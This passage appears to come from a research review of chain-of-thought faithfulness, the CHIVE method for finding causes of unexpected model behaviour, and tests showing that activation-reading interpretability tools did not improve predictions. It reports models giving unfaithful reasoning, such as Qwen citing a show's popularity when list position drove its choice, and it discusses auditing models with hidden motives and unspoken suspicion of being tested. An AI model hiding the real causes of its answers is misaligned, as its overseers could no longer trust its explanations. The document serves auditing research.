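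*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) tests a training method on both hints and general questions. (The method is also abbreviated CST but is unrelated to Causal Self-Talk.) A second model, the simulator, reads the first model's reasoning and predicts how that model would answer an altered question. Training favours reasoning that leads to correct predictions. If the reasoning misleads the simulator, the first model rewrites it, for example to say that it is adjusting its answer to suit the user, and is then trained on the new version. The model can keep following hints as long as its reasoning shows when it does.

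With hints, the simulator's score rose by about 35 points out of 100. This score is the square root of *a* × *b*, where *a* is the share of hint-influenced answers that the simulator correctly identifies and *b* is the share of uninfluenced answers that it correctly identifies. On one set of logic questions, *a* rose from 12 to 87 per cent, with false alarms below 3 per cent.

For the general test, a language model wrote related questions, such as one asking for the least of something instead of the most. The simulator's accuracy rose by only about 2 points. On two of the four main datasets, it rose because the model's answers became more consistent, not because its reasoning became more informative. On a fifth dataset, MMLU, accuracy did not rise. Training on either hints or general questions did not help with the other. Training on hints raised the score from 34 to 72 for hints that argued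 for an answer, but only from 53 to 57 for hints that argued against one.

The 35 points and the 2 points are on different scales, and Hase and Potts chose the general questions to be surprising to the simulator, so the ratio between the gains means little. The results are still a good reason to distrust evidence that comes only from hints.

### How CHIVE works

CHIVE starts with behaviour that nobody planted and searches for its cause in four steps:

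1. Sample. The target model writes 30 responses to each of several thousand prompts, mostly from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
2. Screen. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and picks out unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30 per cent of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question for detecting the behaviour, which stays fixed from then on.
3. Investigate. An agent based on the same Claude model edits the prompt in 10 to 15 different ways. The target responds to each version 30 times, and another model uses the fixed question to count how often the behaviour occurs.
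4. Verify. A judge scores from 1 to 10 how well the experiments support the agent's explanation. CHIVE keeps the investigation if five such scores average at least 8.

Debrief tested TacAir-Soar in much the same way, but it had a list of named attributes to remove, whereas CHIVE's agent has to come up with edits that might matter.

In one conversation, the model Gemma-3-27B had to explain an animation script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down and adds min. For randomNum(10, 2), the first two steps give a whole number from 0 to 9, so the result is between 2 and 11. Gemma put the range at 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses, even though it traced the individual steps correctly. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. It also tried other edits:

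| Version of the prompt | Responses with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| Original, with "max" and "min" | 87% |
| Renamed "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Renamed "multiplier" and "offset" | 10% |
| Renamed "range" and "offset" | 20% |
| Renamed "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Only "max" renamed | 17% |
| Only "min" renamed | 7% |
| Function shown without the rest of the script | 93% |
| Comment added on what the parameters do | 73% |
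| Request to look for bugs added | 43% |

The agent concluded that names suggesting an upper and a lower limit override Gemma's arithmetic, and that the error becomes common only when both names suggest limits. The table supports this well. But the agent also rejected the idea that Gemma was avoiding criticism of the user's code, even though asking Gemma to find bugs halved the error rate. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of the written explanations to be partly wrong or incomplete, so they use only the measured effects of edits as correct answers in their tests.

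CHIVE can also catch misleading reasoning when the prompt contains no planted hint. One prompt asked Qwen3-8B to choose two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. The model always chose *Phineas and Ferb*, and its reasoning cited the show's popularity. The show was first on the list, and when the agent moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

### From experiments to test questions

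Each investigation provides up to four claims. A claim states that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues label it true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. They discard anything in between, partly because a rate based on 30 responses is imprecise. Renaming the parameters "a" and "b" changed the error rate by 83 points, so that claim is labelled true. The false claims are plausible because they come from ideas the agent chose to test.

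Further filters removed claims with a vague cause, edits that changed several things at once, and results that a second attempt did not reproduce. For Gemma, they reduced the number of claims from 4,433 to 1,294. The main conclusions were the same without the filters.

An investigation costs about $1.90 for test data and $0.90 for training data, where each investigation uses fewer experiments and responses. These figures include the cost of using the Claude model to investigate but not the cost of running the target. The open-weight model Qwen3.5-397B can run the investigations for less than a tenth of the price.

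### Tools that read activations did not help

To test the tools, Karvonen and colleagues gave a predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, a transcript and a claim, and asked for the probability that the claim was true. Some predictors had only the transcript, while others could also call an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder up to five times. The score, AUROC, is the probability that the predictor rates a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

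| Information available | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| With NLA | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

No tool improved any predictor, and two tools made Gemini much worse. The tools also didn't help when Qwen3-8B was the target, with or without written reasoning. Varying the number of tool calls or tokens examined changed Opus's score by between −0.012 and +0.004, which is indistinguishable from no effect. The researchers even had Claude Fable 5 spend a night improving the prompts and settings. All four researchers had helped to develop activation oracles, and three had also worked on NLAs, so they had little reason to want this result.

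The tool outputs usually mentioned both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour, but almost never connected the two. Among 479 true claims about Gemma, the NLA descriptions that the predictor requested stated the causal link for only three (0.6 per cent). Reading the descriptions of every token raised this to 1.2 per cent. Weaker clues appeared for 47 per cent of true claims and 30 per cent of false ones, but they added almost nothing to what the transcript already showed.

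The descriptions changed the predictor's answers, usually towards predicting that an edit would have no effect. With the NLA, Opus's accuracy fell from 73 to 63 per cent on true claims and rose from 74 to 81 per cent on false ones.

In one case, the user asked about streamers' goals on the video site Twitch without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc". It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt. From the transcript alone, the predictor gave a 0.56 probability that changing this default would matter, and it did. The NLA's descriptions referred to famous streamers, and xQc is one. Given these descriptions, the predictor concluded that Gemma had come up with the name on its own and lowered the probability to 0.32.

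### Why the tools did better on altered models

The same kinds of tools had helped auditors in earlier tests, where researchers had trained a model to have a secret or a hidden motive. Karvonen and colleagues point out that such training often leaves something in the activations that isn't in the prompt. For example, an auditor can find a secret word by looking at which concepts are active as the model begins its reply and picking one that doesn't appear in the conversation.

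This strategy doesn't help with the randomNum error. The words "max" and "min" are in the prompt, so finding them in the activations is unsurprising. The predictor needs to know what effect they have, and the tools rarely show that.

A common defence of these tools is that they suggest ideas for researchers to test by other means. Karvonen and colleagues tested this defence on four cases in which an NLA had revealed the cause of odd behaviour, including the model that replied in Russian to English messages. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for five possible causes. In every case, the cause the NLA had revealed was among the first three guesses at least 60 per cent of the time. However, people who already knew the causes wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier. The tools could still be useful for scanning many transcripts for odd behaviour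 that nobody has noticed yet.

### Training models to predict the effects of edits

In the training experiments, the target model answered yes-or-no questions about its own conversations. After one of its responses, it received a claim about an edit and judged it. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 36,824 claims from investigations by Claude Opus. They trained the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on 40,368 claims from investigations it had run on itself, so its improvement could not come from imitating a stronger model.

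Models often get such questions wrong without training. In an example from *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, a misleading statement added to a school mathematics problem changed GPT-5.5's answer from 623 to 622 in 9 of 10 attempts and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all 10. Both models predicted that their answer would stay the same.

Neither Qwen model's training targeted hints, but both improved at judging whether a hint had changed their answer. The hint had changed the answer in half of the test cases, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The accuracies below are calculated from the published rates of correct and false "yes" answers. Opus answered the same questions by reading the transcript.

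| Model | Type of hint | Before training | After training | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | User's opinion on a moral question | 50% | 86.5% | 77.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | Suggested answer to a quiz question | 50% | 65% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | User's opinion on a moral question | 50% | 55.5% | 64.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Suggested answer to a quiz question | 59% | 72% | 79.5% |

Before training, the small model almost always answered yes and the large one usually answered no. Part of the improvement came from correcting these biases, but AUROC, which does not depend on them, also rose. After training, the large model still tended to answer no, and it identified only 11 per cent of the cases in which the user's opinion had changed its moral judgement.

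Both models also improved on new CHIVE claims, including claims about conversations from PETRI, an automated tool that tests models for bad behaviour. On each set, their AUROC was within 0.03 of Opus's. On the unfiltered claims, the small model scored 0.015 higher than Opus and the large one 0.033 higher, mostly because of claims where the cause was vague.

The skill therefore carried over further than in earlier work with hints, although the test questions all had the same form as the training questions. Other kinds of question may require a different training method. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, reinforcement learning on one kind of question about a model's own behaviour often helped with other kinds, while training on example answers did not reliably help.

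### Training models to explain themselves

A yes-or-no prediction can't reveal a cause the user hasn't thought of. Karvonen and colleagues therefore also trained the models to answer "Why did you do that?" with a report like the one on randomNum, which lists causes, rejected ideas and the experiments behind them.

In the hint test, the large model's accuracy at identifying when a hint was responsible rose from 0.59 to 0.68, compared with 0.64 for Opus. The small model did not improve. It had learned to cite the user's opinion as the cause in 84 per cent of cases where that opinion had changed its answer, but also in 82 per cent of cases where it hadn't. Opus cited the user's opinion in every case.

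The researchers then gave the explanations to other models and asked them to predict the effects of edits. Explanations from the untrained models made no difference. Those from the trained models helped weak predictors but made strong ones worse, because they confidently described specific experiments and were often wrong. By contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reported a benefit, possibly because its models explained decisions about tables of data, not odd behaviour in long conversations.

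The trained models may have learned more than the measures show. When an investigation had one clear trigger, such as a particular phrase, the models named it more often than before training. Karvonen and colleagues treat this result as preliminary because the same system produced the training reports and the correct answers.

### Conflicting results on privileged access

Karvonen and colleagues also looked for privileged access, using the two-model test that Binder and colleagues devised. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same 23,944 claims about Qwen, then repeated this with claims about Llama. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, so the test gave no evidence of privileged access.

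In their experiment on removing hints, Li and colleagues had found the opposite with the same pair of models. Their explainers also had to name the new answer, but this doesn't fully account for the difference. On the part that asked only whether the answer would change, Qwen scored 87.0 out of 100 about itself, while Llama scored 70.5 about Qwen. The advantage was much smaller with Llama as the target, where Llama scored 74.2 and Qwen scored 71.3.

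Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why the results differ, but suggest two possible reasons. The effect may be fragile, since Binder and colleagues found no such advantage with hints. Or a model may first have to learn the target's general habits before private information helps. Li and colleagues used about 12,600 training questions of a single kind, which may be enough to learn those habits, whereas CHIVE's claims cover many kinds of behaviour.

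Self-simulation might also explain the difference, since it could work for the single-letter answers in Li and colleagues' experiment but not for the long responses in the CHIVE experiments. None of these experiments tests this idea directly, and it doesn't explain why there was no advantage in Binder and colleagues' hint test.

Other evidence is also mixed. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* found that Qwen could predict Llama's behaviour better than Llama could, but that Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B had an advantage in predicting their own behaviour. Guo and colleagues found an advantage over a nearly identical model, again in tests with hints. So far, privileged access seems to depend on the task and the models, and there is little sign of it in predictions about everyday behaviour.

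### Limits of prediction as a test

The tools in CHIVE's test are only allowed to read activations. A predictor that could edit the prompt could see the edit's effect instead of predicting it, and one that could change activations might come close to doing the same. The test therefore excludes activation patching and steering (pushing activations in a chosen direction), which provide some of the best evidence about what a network uses. It is also unclear how high a read-only tool could score, since some effects may be impossible to predict without trying the edit.

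CHIVE also covers only behaviour that a change to the prompt can explain. People most want interpretability tools for questions that changing the prompt can't answer, such as whether a model privately suspected it was being tested. Karvonen and colleagues argue that failure on questions with known answers is a bad sign for these harder ones. That is reasonable, but an unspoken suspicion may be more like a secret word than the randomNum error, because it could leave a concept in the activations that is missing from the transcript. The tools have had most success with concepts of that kind.

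Predicting behaviour also differs from describing internal computation. Karvonen and colleagues define an explanation as a claim about behaviour that experiments can test. For example, "The parameter names caused the error" could be true of two networks that process the names differently. A tool might describe Gemma's activations correctly and still score no better than the transcript, because the description doesn't show what an edit would do. The information needed to predict that may be in the network's weights or circuits, or in the activations in a form that current tools miss.

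A good score is equally weak evidence that a model has introspected, because Opus predicted other models' behaviour about as well from the text alone.
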